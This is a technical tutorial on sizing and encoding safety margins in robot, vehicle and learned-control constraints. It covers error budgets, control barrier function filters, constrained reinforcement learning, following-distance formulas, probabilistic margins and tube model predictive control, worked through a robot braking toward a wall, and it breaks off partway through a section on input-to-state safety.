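# Safety margins in constraints: how to size, encode, tune and check them, and what they cost

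## What a safety margin is and what it costs

A safety margin is the gap between the limit that matters and a stricter limit that designers impose on an automated system. Robots, aircraft and learned control policies need such gaps because distance readings are inaccurate, models of motion are slightly wrong and commands arrive late, so a system that aims exactly at a limit will sometimes end up past it. The drawback is conservatism, meaning that the margin also restricts the system when nothing would have gone wrong without it.

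A small example illustrates most of the ideas. A robot drives straight at a wall at 1 m/s. It can brake at 2 m/s² and must not touch the wall.

### The robot and the wall

The *true limit* is the boundary where harm occurs, which here is contact with the wall. Avoiding contact depends on speed as well as distance, because braking from speed v at deceleration a takes v²/(2a) metres. At 1 m/s this robot needs 0.25 m to stop, so if it is 0.2 m from the wall it will hit it even at full braking. No controller with limited braking can maintain p ≥ 0 from every starting speed, where p is the distance to the wall. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) gives the general condition for avoiding contact as p ≥ v²/(2u_max), where u_max is the strongest available braking.

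A test of safety therefore has to take in the whole *state* x, here distance and speed together. A *safety function* h(x) turns the state into one number, zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it is not. For the robot,

h(x) = p − v²/4,

which is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, set out the general vocabulary. The states that meet the specification make up the constraint set, and all the others make up the failure set. A safe set is a part of the constraint set in which some choice of controls can keep the system for good. For the robot, the largest possible safe set is exactly the states with h(x) ≥ 0.

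That formula has no margin yet, because the 0.25 m accounts for the physics but not for error. The designer adds a margin by requiring h(x) ≥ m for some m above zero, so that the robot plans to stop m metres short of the wall. How large m must be depends on how large the errors can get. The states with h between 0 and m form the *buffer zone*, which the robot can enter without harm but should never plan to enter.

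### Why the exact limit fails

If m is zero, the robot brakes when its sensor reads 0.25 m, and with a perfect sensor it stops just at the wall. If the sensor reads 2 cm too long, braking starts at 0.23 m and the robot hits the wall at about 0.28 m/s. If it reads 2 cm too short, the robot stops 2 cm from the wall. If the errors fall on either side equally often, the robot hits the wall on half its runs. A more accurate sensor would make these impacts gentler but no less frequent.

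That one half is a *violation rate*, which is how often a system crosses the true limit. A violation rate needs a unit, because a rate of one in a thousand per step gives a 63% chance of at least one violation over a run of a thousand independent steps.

Optimisation often pushes a system towards its limits, because performance is often best there. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars, with a penalty for collisions and a small penalty for every step. The arm could not observe the pillars' size, and its learned path cleared them by only 9.6 mm on average. It reached the goal without a collision in 92.5% of episodes with pillars of the training size, but in only 69.3% when their radius was 5 mm larger.

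*Fuel-Efficient Formation Flying via Constrained Extremum Seeking* (2026) describes the same pull toward the limit in a different kind of controller. Extremum seeking finds the best setting by wobbling the current one slightly and moving in whichever direction improves the result. When the best setting lies outside the safe set, the method settles near the boundary and the wobble repeatedly carries it across. The remedy is a buffer added to the limit, sized from simulation and flight experiments.

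The effect of an error also depends on where it enters. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) reports runs of one motion planner with different faults. Noise in the distances to the limits made the robot stall short of its goal, as if safe regions were unsafe. When the distances were exact but the model of the robot's speed was wrong, the planner produced a safe arc but the executed path clipped the obstacle, and three of five random seeds ended in violations. I think the faulty motion model is a much worse problem, because nothing in the plan looks wrong.

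### What a margin costs

*Conservatism* is the performance a system loses compared with the best it could do within the true limit. The wall robot, for example, parks m metres further from the wall than it needs to, so it can't dock with a charger that sticks out less than m metres.

*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) shows the trade-off on a simulated arm whose controllers used slightly wrong inertial data for the links. The controllers did not account for such errors, so the experimenters added hand-tuned margins to the joint limits and obstacle sizes, and ran 100 simulations at each level of error. Larger margins reduced the number of failed tasks but worsened performance.

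A margin can also be too large to use. *Online Optimal Control with Affine Constraints* (2020) gives a theorem that requires the margin to be large enough to cover the total approximation error, but small enough that some allowed controller remains. Both conditions can hold only if the errors are small. A system with poor sensors or a poor model may therefore have no workable margin until the designer reduces the errors.

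### Safety filters and constrained Markov decision processes

Most methods for enforcing limits come from two frameworks. One is the *safety filter*, which sits between a controller and the machine and changes a proposed action only as much as needed to meet the safety condition. Wang and colleagues divide it into a monitor that checks the action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe on its own, and an intervention scheme that overrides the action when the check fails. In the wall robot, the monitor computes h, the fallback is full braking, and the brakes come on when h falls to m. The monitor has to look ahead because, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out, an action that breaks no limit now can still lead to states from which failure is unavoidable. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues flew a safety filter on a modified F-16 (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). In fourteen test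 scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within its limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot tried to break them. It did not affect handling away from those limits.

The other framework comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds a second signal called cost, which records unsafe events. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost is at or below a limit d. The wall robot might earn reward for progress and incur a cost of 1 for each time step it touches the wall, so d would cap the expected number of those steps in a run. The limit is applied during training, so no component is needed between the policy and the motors.

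*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that safety filters need not reduce performance, despite their reputation for doing so. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. A policy trained with this filter can, in the long run, reach the same reward as the best policy that never fails. On two simulated driving tasks, a filter checked each action by simulating a stop after it. There were no violations with this filter, and the final reward matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training.

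The loss must then come from keeping the system in a smaller set than necessary, which is what a margin does. But the theorem assumes an exact filter, and a learned approximation in the same experiments allowed some violations. Margins are used to guard against that kind of error.

### Four places to put a margin

| Where the margin goes | What it changes | The wall robot |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary itself | Which states the system may enter | Treats a line m metres short of the wall as the wall |
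| The condition on how fast the boundary may be approached | How quickly h may fall as it nears zero | Leaves the wall where it is and slows down earlier |
| The cost signal | Which behaviour scores best in training | Loses reward for being near the wall, before any contact |
| The limit on total cost | How much expected cost a policy may run up | Trains against a lower limit on contact steps than the specification sets |

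Moving the boundary gives the most direct protection. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026), which is about keeping data from getting older than a deadline, states that such a margin absorbs any execution error of size ε if the margin is at least ε times the steepness of the constraint's response to the action. The margin does not absorb errors larger than the ε it was sized for.

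The approach condition comes from *control barrier functions* (CBFs), which are safety functions for which some allowed action always keeps h from falling too fast. In the simplest case, h may fall no faster than γh, where γ is the *barrier gain*. A low gain makes the system slow down far from the boundary. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats an explicit parameter of this kind as a design requirement because it sets the tradeoff between performance and early intervention. The first two places interact. In tests on a real robot, *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* (2025) reports that the system became less conservative as the gain rose from 0.5 to 4 with a small margin added to the condition. Gains of 10 to 30 without that margin led to violations.

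A margin in the cost signal is a *proximity cost*, a penalty for being near danger. When Hao added one to the arm's reward, the average clearance grew from 9.6 mm to 47.9 mm and the path became about 19% longer. A margin on the total is a form of *constraint tightening*, which means replacing a limit with a stricter one during planning or training. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) tightens the limit heavily early in training, when estimates are poor, and relaxes it as data come in.

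### Constraints and penalties

A hard constraint removes actions, while a penalty leaves every action available and subtracts reward for some of them, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. If a robot loses 10 points for touching the wall and gains 12 for reaching the charger behind it, the best policy is to hit the wall.

Kim calls systems that rely on penalties "safety-informed" at best, and compared penalties with a filter on a simulated robot moving through crowds. Among 20 moving obstacles, a policy with ordinary training collided in 19.4% of episodes. Adding training penalties for breaking a CBF condition reduced this to 15.6%, putting a filter on the original policy reduced it to 10.8%, and using both reduced it to 9.8%. Collisions still occurred with the filter. A hard constraint guarantees nothing when no allowed action exists, which can happen when several constraints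 can't all be satisfied within the robot's physical limits.

Another defect of penalties is that their size sets a rate of exchange between the objective and safety but doesn't control the resulting level of safety. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) explains this with a small example. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals ε. If the constraint is replaced with a penalty, so that the objective becomes cos x + c·sin x, no value of c gives that solution. For any c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0, which is as conservative as possible.

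This failure depends on the shape of the problem. For convex problems the right coefficient exists, though one still has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues also accept penalties for soft preferences, which have no required level. They concede that a constraint satisfied on training data can still fail on new data, so a learned policy may need a margin even if it was trained with a proper constraint.

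### Every step or on average

A limit can apply to every step or only to an average, in which case individual steps can exceed it. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) puts matters like energy use under a limit on a whole episode's expected cost, and accident avoidance under a limit on each step. The usual CMDP limits expected cost over the whole episode. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a variant, the state-wise CMDP, with a hard cost constraint at every step.

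*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a limit on expected cost does not guarantee anything about a single run. In Safety Gymnasium, a common benchmark, the limit is often 25. A policy meets that limit exactly if nine out of ten episodes have zero cost and the tenth has a cost of 250.

A limit on the average number of violations can still control the chance of any violation if it is low enough. If the expected number of unsafe steps in a run is at most δ, the probability of at least one unsafe step is also at most δ, because every run with a violation contributes at least one step to the average. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its training constraint on this relation. The converse does not hold, so the constraint is also conservative and can rule out policies whose failure probability is acceptable. For example, if violations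 come in bursts of ten steps, a policy that fails in a fraction δ of its runs averages 10δ unsafe steps per run and is ruled out.

Averaging over training also hides violations. If one episode stays 10 units under the cost limit and the next goes 10 over, the conventional tally of violations is zero. Zuo and colleagues use a "strong" tally, which adds up only the excesses and gives 10. It is meant for uses such as automated anaesthesia, where safe episodes do not undo the harm from an unsafe one.

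Setting the cost limit to zero leaves no room to trade safety for reward, and many learning methods then stop being useful. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) compared eleven methods under a zero limit. On a task in which a simulated car drives to goals among hazards, the highest share of episodes without any violation was 89%, from a method whose average reward was −2.1. The paper's own method had an average reward of +2.1, with 66% of episodes free of violations.

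## Working out how large the margin must be

Designers size a margin by listing every error that could push the system past the true limit, bounding each one, and combining the bounds. The result is an *error budget*.

### The wall robot's budget

The wall robot's braking distance, v²/(2a), is 0.25 m at 1 m/s. Suppose that 0.15 s also passes between a sensor reading and the start of braking, which adds 0.15 m at that speed. If the position reading can be off by up to 0.05 m, the wall may be that much closer than it appears. The robot therefore has to act when its sensor reads

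0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.45 m.

The safety function h(x) = p − v²/4 already includes the 0.25 m, so the margin m is the remaining 0.20 m. Simple addition is right here because a late brake and a bad reading can happen in the same run.

| Speed | Braking | Reaction | Position error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.08 m | 0.05 m | 0.19 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.15 m | 0.05 m | 0.45 m |
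| 2 m/s | 1.00 m | 0.30 m | 0.05 m | 1.35 m |

A fixed distance of 0.45 m wastes 0.26 m at half speed, and at 2 m/s it is 0.9 m too short. It is better to keep the budget as a formula, which also gives the highest safe speed at each distance:

v = √(a²τ² + 2a(p − e)) − aτ,

where p is the distance reading, τ is the reaction time and e is the position error. This comes to 1 m/s at a reading of 0.45 m and 0.53 m/s at 0.20 m, so the robot can creep up to the wall instead of stopping well short of it.

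Errors in speed or braking strength belong in the braking-distance formula. Brakes that are 10% weaker lengthen the braking distance from 0.25 m to 0.28 m. A speed reading that is 5% too low adds about as much, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Each error bound also holds only for the conditions it came from, so brake tests on a dry floor give no bound for a wet one.

### Why a margin on position alone is not enough

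The braking term comes from a short derivation. A body at distance p moves towards a wall at speed v, and its strongest deceleration is u_max. Under full braking its speed after t seconds is v − u_max·t, which reaches zero at t = v/u_max. By then it has covered

v·t − ½·u_max·t² = v²/(2u_max).

Braking more gently than u_max leaves the speed at least as high at every moment, so the body travels at least as far before stopping. It can therefore avoid contact exactly when p ≥ v²/(2u_max).

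Leaving speed out of the constraint and requiring only p ≥ m doesn't work, even if m is generous. Brakes change the speed gradually, so a body that reaches p = m while still moving inwards crosses the line immediately. Kim gives a deliberately extreme example of a body that starts at the wall and moves into it at the speed of light, but the same thing happens at any line and any inward speed. A larger m only moves the line. It doesn't reliably protect the wall either, because a body at p = m hits the wall if its inward speed exceeds √(2u_max·m). For the wall robot with m = 0.45 m, that is 1.34 m/s, even with no delay or sensor error.

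Freire and Nicotra (2024), in *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions*, give the general result that if no choice of controls can keep the system inside a set, no valid control barrier function exists for that set, and the designer has to find a smaller set. A fixed limit on position works if something else caps the speed at v_max, with m = v_max²/(2u_max), but the robot then keeps the distance needed to stop from top speed even when it is moving slowly.

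### Robots near people

Factories use the same kind of budget when robots and people share a space, except that here the obstacle walks. In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot slows or stops before a person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots from 2016, defines the *protective separation distance* for this purpose. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, reproduce its formula:

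S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

The table explains the terms and shows two worked examples, one for a UR10e arm from *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) and one for a KUKA arm from Himmelsbach and colleagues. A dash marks a term that the example omits.

| Term | What it covers | UR10e at 5 m/s | KUKA at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 0.166 m | 1.600 m |
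| S_r | Distance the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.020 m | 1.250 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot moves while braking | 0.050 m | 0.072 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | – | – |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | – | – |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | 0.00005 m | – |
| S_p | Total | 0.236 m | 2.922 m |

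Both examples assume the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the default when nothing measures their speed. The UR10e reacts in 4 ms and stops in 100 ms, so S_h is 1.6 × 0.104 = 0.166 m. The KUKA totals imply half a second to react and another half to stop, which makes S_h 1.6 m. The distance in the KUKA example is twelve times that in the UR10e example, almost entirely because the robot takes longer to react and stop, so a faster reaction would shorten it far more than a more accurate position sensor would.

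The UR10e total is probably too low, because an arm that slows at a constant rate from 5 m/s to rest in 100 ms travels 0.25 m, five times the stopping distance in the example. Both totals also leave out C and Z_d, which depend on the sensors, so neither is suitable for a real workplace.

*Safe physical HRI* (2019) notes that the distance applies between every person in the shared space and every moving part of the robot system that could hurt them. A designer can calculate it once from worst-case values or keep updating it from measured speeds. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, the robot typically runs at one constant speed that suits the most restrictive collision possible at that workplace, which makes every task take longer. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes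 the alternative, in which continuous tracking of people lets a robot keep working with someone about 0.2 m away.

Himmelsbach and colleagues propose dropping S_h when the approaching object is a vehicle, which would cut the KUKA distance from 2.92 m to 1.32 m. They classify an object as a person if a thermal camera reads above 24 °C. A vehicle with a hot motor would count as a person, which only wastes time. Mistaking a person for a vehicle is dangerous, and one of their two cameras could not tell a person from an empty room beyond 2 m. If a classifier decides when to drop a term from the budget, the budget needs to include the classifier's errors.

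The formula now has more authority than it did in 2016. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the old and new editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 2 of the 2025 edition absorbed the technical specification. Clause 5.14.5 covers speed and separation monitoring. The distance formulas are in Annex L, which is normative, meaning it must be followed to comply with the standard.

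### Following distance for cars

For cars, the best-known budget is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye developed. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define the minimum gap between a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f as

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

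or zero if this is negative. The front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the model allows for. For the response time ρ the rear car keeps going and even accelerates at a, which gives the first two terms. It then brakes at b_min, the weakest braking it promises to apply, and the third term is the distance it needs. The last term is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

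Take both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². These values are only for illustration. The gap is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m.

With no response time, the required distance would still be 25 m, purely because the front car can brake twice as hard as the minimum assumed for the rear car. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates critical driving scenarios for testing, names the response time and the weak-braking assumption as the main reasons RSS distances are conservative.

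To prove that this gap suffices, it is enough to check the distance between the cars at the start and at the end, because it is smallest at one of those two points. The front car brakes harder, so once the two speeds are equal, the rear car is faster from then on and the distance shrinks until both have stopped. Thusitha Parakrama found a small error in an early version of the derivation, and Braun (2018) corrected it in *Minimum safe distance*. Adding up the distances confirms the formula above. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also proved in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that the model rules out collisions along the lane and is optimal in that direction.

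The proof holds only if b_min is smaller than b_max, so anyone who borrows the formula should check this. *ScenePilot* handles the general case by taking the larger of two bounds, because a rear car with stronger brakes can come closest to the front car while both are still moving. Suppose the rear car is moving at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is moving at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². Comparing stopping distances gives a required gap of 6.25 m. But the rear car gains 12.5 m before the speeds match, so if it started 6.25 m behind, it would hit the front car.

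RSS assumes that the front car brakes no harder than b_max. If it brakes harder, the proof no longer holds and a collision is possible. An infinite b_max would cover any braking, but the rear car would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. The gap in the example would grow to 65.4 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally. The budget makes these assumptions explicit, but someone must still decide how much risk to accept. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, since these determine what drivers may assume about each other. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* likewise leaves them to discussions among industry, standards bodies and regulators.

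*VLM-CASE* (2026) ties the braking term to the road surface and adds a separate distance for poor visibility. This distance grows with speed and is zero when visibility is perfect. Keeping it separate makes sense because fog makes hazards harder to locate but doesn't affect the brakes.

### Worst cases and probabilities

All these budgets add worst cases. That can be wasteful if the worst cases rarely coincide, and it is impossible if an error has no firm upper bound. A *chance constraint* instead requires that the probability of a violation be at most a chosen ε. Sharma and Sivaranjani (2023), in *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, argue for this approach, saying that worst-case design is too conservative in many applications and that many can tolerate a small risk.

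If an error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the margin is z·σ, where z depends on the acceptable risk. For a 1% risk that the error exceeds the margin in the dangerous direction, z is 2.33. With σ = 0.05 m, the margin is 0.116 m.

That is more than twice the wall robot's budgeted 0.05 m, which was a hard bound. Data sheets often don't make clear whether a figure like "±5 cm" is a hard bound or one standard deviation. If it is one standard deviation, an allowance of 0.05 m is too small on about 16% of readings.

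When several errors are independent, their variances add, so a combined margin is smaller than the sum of separate margins. Suppose the reaction time also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.04 s, which is 0.04 m at 1 m/s. The combined σ is √(0.05² + 0.04²) = 0.064 m, and the 1% margin is 0.149 m. Two separate 1% margins would add up to 0.209 m.

But a 1% risk per step can add up to a high risk over a whole run. The usual remedy is the *union bound*, or Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses it to divide a total risk budget among individual constraints. To keep the total risk over 100 steps to at most 1%, each step can have a risk of 0.01%, which gives a z of 3.72 and a margin of 0.186 m.

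The union bound is always valid, but it can greatly overstate the risk. The overstatement is small when errors are independent. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) gives an example of four steps at 5.5% risk each, where the union bound is 22% and the exact figure for independent errors is 20.3%. In the 100-step case, assuming independence would reduce the margin by less than a tenth of a millimetre.

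Correlation matters much more. Suppose the robot's sensor has an unknown constant offset, drawn once from the same normal distribution. Then every step has the dangerous error or none does, so the risk for the run equals the risk for one step, and 0.116 m is enough. The union bound counts the same bad offset a hundred times and gives 0.186 m, 60% more. Real errors usually fall between these extremes, because a robot that is off course now will probably still be off course a tenth of a second later.

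Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, measured the effect. They planned 100 paths through random simulated environments and estimated each path's true collision risk from 100,000 simulated runs. The union bound had a mean absolute error of 40.6%. Hunter's bound, which subtracts the probability that chosen pairs of steps both end in collision, brought this down to 8.6%. A cheaper version uses only neighbouring steps:

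P(any collision) ≤ Σ p_t − Σ p_(t−1,t),

where p_t is the risk at step t and p_(t−1,t) is the probability of a collision at both t − 1 and t. Its error was 10.3%, and it took 0.18 s per path, against 47 s for the simulations. The planner had only kept the intended path clear of obstacles, with no margin, so the risks were high. With small risks the error in absolute terms would be smaller, though the margin could still be much too large.

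Shorter time steps make the union bound looser. Splitting each of the wall robot's steps into ten raises the margin from 0.186 m to 0.213 m, even though the motion is the same. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) describes this effect and notes that planners then reject paths that may have been acceptable. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020) calls the result "severely conservative". With very long steps, however, a robot can clip an obstacle between two checks.

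Very small risks also depend on the far tail of the distribution, where a designer has few observations and the normal curve may not fit. Conformal calibration sets the margin from ranked past errors, without assuming a particular curve.

### Tube model predictive control

The wall robot moves in one dimension and has one obstacle. *Tube model predictive control* works out margins for systems with many states and limits. Ordinary model predictive control (MPC) plans a short sequence of actions by optimisation, carries out the first one and then plans again. The tube version plans as if there were no disturbances, but leaves room around the plan for every error that could occur.

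Calafiore (2026), in *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates*, sets out the linear case. The actual state is the planned state plus an error e, and a feedback rule adds a correction Ke to the planned action. The error then develops as

e(t+1) = (A + BK)·e(t) + w(t),

where A and B describe the system and w is the new disturbance. The tube is the set of errors that can arise. The planner shrinks each limit by that set, in an operation called the *Pontryagin difference*: it keeps only the planned states that stay within the limit whichever error in the set occurs. If a robot must stay between 0 and 10 m along a corridor and can be off by 0.2 m either way, the plan has to stay between 0.2 and 9.8 m.

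Limits on actions shrink as well, because the feedback needs some of the available force. If corrections can use up to 0.3 m/s² of the wall robot's 2 m/s² of braking, that leaves only 1.7 m/s² for the plan, and the planned braking distance rises from 0.25 m to 0.29 m.

Feedback is also what stops the tube from growing without limit. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) designs such a controller for a two-wheeled balancing robot. The size of its tube follows

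δ(i+1) = 0.815·δ(i) + δ(1).

If the first step's error has size 1, the tube has size 1.8 after two steps and 4.7 after ten, and it never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.815) = 5.4. Without the shrinking factor it would reach 10 after ten steps and keep growing. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses the same pattern for mobile robots. Each new plan starts from the measured state with a tube of size zero, so the limits tighten only for later steps.

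The tube also helps guarantee that the planner always has a valid plan. At each new step, the planner can take the old plan, drop the first action and add a safe action at the end. This works only if the errors stay inside the tube and the tightened sets aren't empty. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) states that if the sets are empty, the designer must reduce either the error bound or the time between samples. It also adds a margin for movement between samples, equal to the sampling interval times a bound on how fast the state can change. *Robust MPC for temperature management on electrical transmission lines* (2018) uses a tube controller to keep power lines within their temperature limits, so the method isn't limited to moving systems.

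Tubes can have worst-case or probabilistic bounds, and the union bound causes the same problem as before when the bounds are probabilistic. Calafiore objects that designers often set separate margins for every time step, limit and obstacle and then add up the risks, although a single bad disturbance can affect all of them. He bounds the whole error trajectory at once, so a trajectory that is extreme at ten steps counts as one failure. In his numerical experiments, this reduced the tightening without making the system less safe. The guarantee covers one planning horizon, and extending it over repeated plans requires a union bound again.

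### Common mistakes

**Counting an error twice.** *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets out a following-distance model based on UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping. When both cars drive at 20 m/s, the model's safe distance is 38.4 m, including a 2 m gap for when both have stopped. But the model also subtracts 2 m from the measured distance before comparing it with the safe distance, so the rear car has to stay 40.4 m behind. The extra 2 m makes little difference on a motorway but matters a lot in a queue.

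A similar mistake is to multiply a robot's full speed by its whole stopping time. This overestimates the stopping distance, because a robot that brakes steadily averages only half its full speed while braking. It does move at full speed during the reaction time, so only the braking part of the distance is halved.

**Padding at every layer.** Suppose the perception team enlarges the wall by 0.20 m, the planning team keeps another 0.20 m from the enlarged wall, and the safety filter adds another 0.20 m. The robot now has a 0.60 m margin, although the budget required only 0.20 m, and no team can see the total. The whole system should have one budget, with each layer responsible for particular lines in it. The perception system should report its best estimate and the error bound separately, so that only one later component adds the margin.

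**Leaving out delay.** Without the reaction time, the wall robot's budget is 0.30 m. When the sensor reads 0.30 m, the wall is at most 0.35 m away, and the robot needs 0.40 m to react and stop, so it hits the wall on every run. If the reading is accurate, it hits at 0.63 m/s. The reaction time has to include the interval between sensor readings, computing, communication, and the time the brakes need to take hold. Computing and communication delays are easy to miss if part of the system runs elsewhere. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run outside the car, where a slow network would lengthen the response time. In the 20 m/s example, another 0.1 s adds 3.2 m to the gap. The car travels only 2 m in that time, but the formula also allows for it speeding up and then needing longer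 to stop.

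## Margins in control barrier functions

An error budget gives the distance a system should keep from its true limit. A control barrier function (CBF) turns that distance into a condition on every action. Designers can add a margin to different parts of the condition, and the choice affects how the system approaches the limit and how far a disturbance can push the system past it.

### The condition and the filter

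The CBF condition is

ḣ ≥ −γh,

where ḣ is the rate of change of the safety function h and γ is the barrier gain, measured per second. When h is large it may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of fall drops to zero as h does.

A simplified wall robot reaches any commanded speed instantly. Its safety function h is its distance from the limit in metres, so ḣ is minus the approach speed, and the condition caps that speed at γh. With γ = 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 1 m away, 1 m/s from 0.5 m and 0.2 m/s from 0.1 m.

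To see why h can't become negative, multiply it by e^(γt). The product changes at the rate e^(γt)·(ḣ + γh), which is zero or more whenever the condition holds. The product therefore never drops below its starting value, h(0), and dividing by e^(γt) gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt).

So if h starts at zero or above, it stays at zero or above. The proof needs the condition to hold at every instant and for the real ḣ, not just the ḣ the model predicts. Margins are for cases where one of these requirements fails. The result also holds if γh is replaced by a class-K function α(h), meaning any continuous function that is zero at h = 0 and increases with h.

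A safety filter enforces the condition by solving a small optimisation problem, called a *quadratic program*, at each control step. For many machines ḣ has the form a(x) + b(x)·u, where u is the command, a(x) is how fast h would change with no command, and b(x) is how strongly the command affects h. The filter's task is to

minimise |u − u_nom|² subject to a(x) + b(x)·u ≥ −γh(x),

where u_nom is the command from the ordinary controller. With a single condition and no limits on u, the answer is a formula, which Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, derive. The filter keeps u_nom if it meets the condition, and otherwise shifts it in the direction of b(x) until the two sides are equal. For the simplified robot, the result is the smaller of the proposed speed and γh.

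The real wall robot has brakes with a limit of 2 m/s², and its safety function is h = p − v²/4. Braking at u changes h at the rate −v + uv/2, so the filter requires

u ≥ 2 − 2γh/v.

With γ = 2 and a speed of 1 m/s, the required braking is zero at h = 0.5 m, 1 m/s² at h = 0.25 m and the full 2 m/s² at h = 0. With γ = 1, braking would start at h = 1 m. The required braking never exceeds the robot's maximum as long as h is not negative.

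### Shrinking the set, adding a term or lowering the gain

Suppose that something pushes the simplified robot towards the limit at up to 0.2 m/s, and think of the limit as a painted line, so that the robot can cross it. If the robot approaches as fast as the filter allows, the worst case is

ḣ = −γh − 0.2.

With γ = 2, h stops falling at −0.1 m. At that point the filter makes the robot back away at 0.2 m/s, which cancels the push. The robot can therefore end up 0.1 m past the line.

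One remedy is to shrink the set to h ≥ δ by applying the condition to h − δ, which gives ḣ ≥ −γ(h − δ). Another is to add a constant σ to the original condition, which gives ḣ ≥ −γh + σ. These are the same thing, because

−γh + σ = −γ(h − σ/γ).

Adding σ therefore shrinks the set by σ/γ. A robot that starts inside the resulting buffer zone moves out of it over time. With a curved class-K function, the two conditions allow different approach speeds, but the robot settles at the same distance if the designer picks δ so that α(δ) = σ.

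Setting σ = 0.2 m/s cancels the worst push, so the robot no longer crosses the line. But it stops 0.1 m short of the line when nothing pushes it, and 0.2 m short when the push is away from the line.

Under a steady push, the robot ends up 0.2/γ metres past the line, so lowering the gain γ instead would take it farther past, even though a slower approach can look safer.

| Gain γ (per second) | Fastest approach from 1 m away | Distance past the line under a steady push of 0.2 m/s |
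|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m |
| 1 | 1 m/s | 0.20 m |
| 2 | 2 m/s | 0.10 m |
| 4 | 4 m/s | 0.05 m |

The last column also gives the distance that the undisturbed robot loses if σ = 0.2, so the added term takes away more space when the gain is low. However, a low gain delays the crossing. If the push acts throughout and the robot starts 1 m away, it crosses the line after 2.5 s with a gain of 0.5 and after 1.2 s with a gain of 2. A low gain can therefore protect the robot during a short task or a brief gust, but do harm over a longer period.

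The robot's braking capacity limits how high the gain can go. A robot that approaches the wall at speed v = γh has to decelerate at γv. At 1 m/s, a gain of γ = 2 requires 2 m/s², which is the wall robot's maximum, and a gain of 4 would require 4 m/s².

### Input-to-state safety

A fixed σ removes the incursion only if the designer knows the size of the disturbance. *Input-to-state safety* starts from a different question, which is how far past the limit a disturbance of a given size can carry the system. Its standard condition is

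ḣ ≥ −γh + |b|²/ε,

where b is again the effect of the command on h, and ε is a positive number that the designer chooses. A smaller ε makes the condition stricter.

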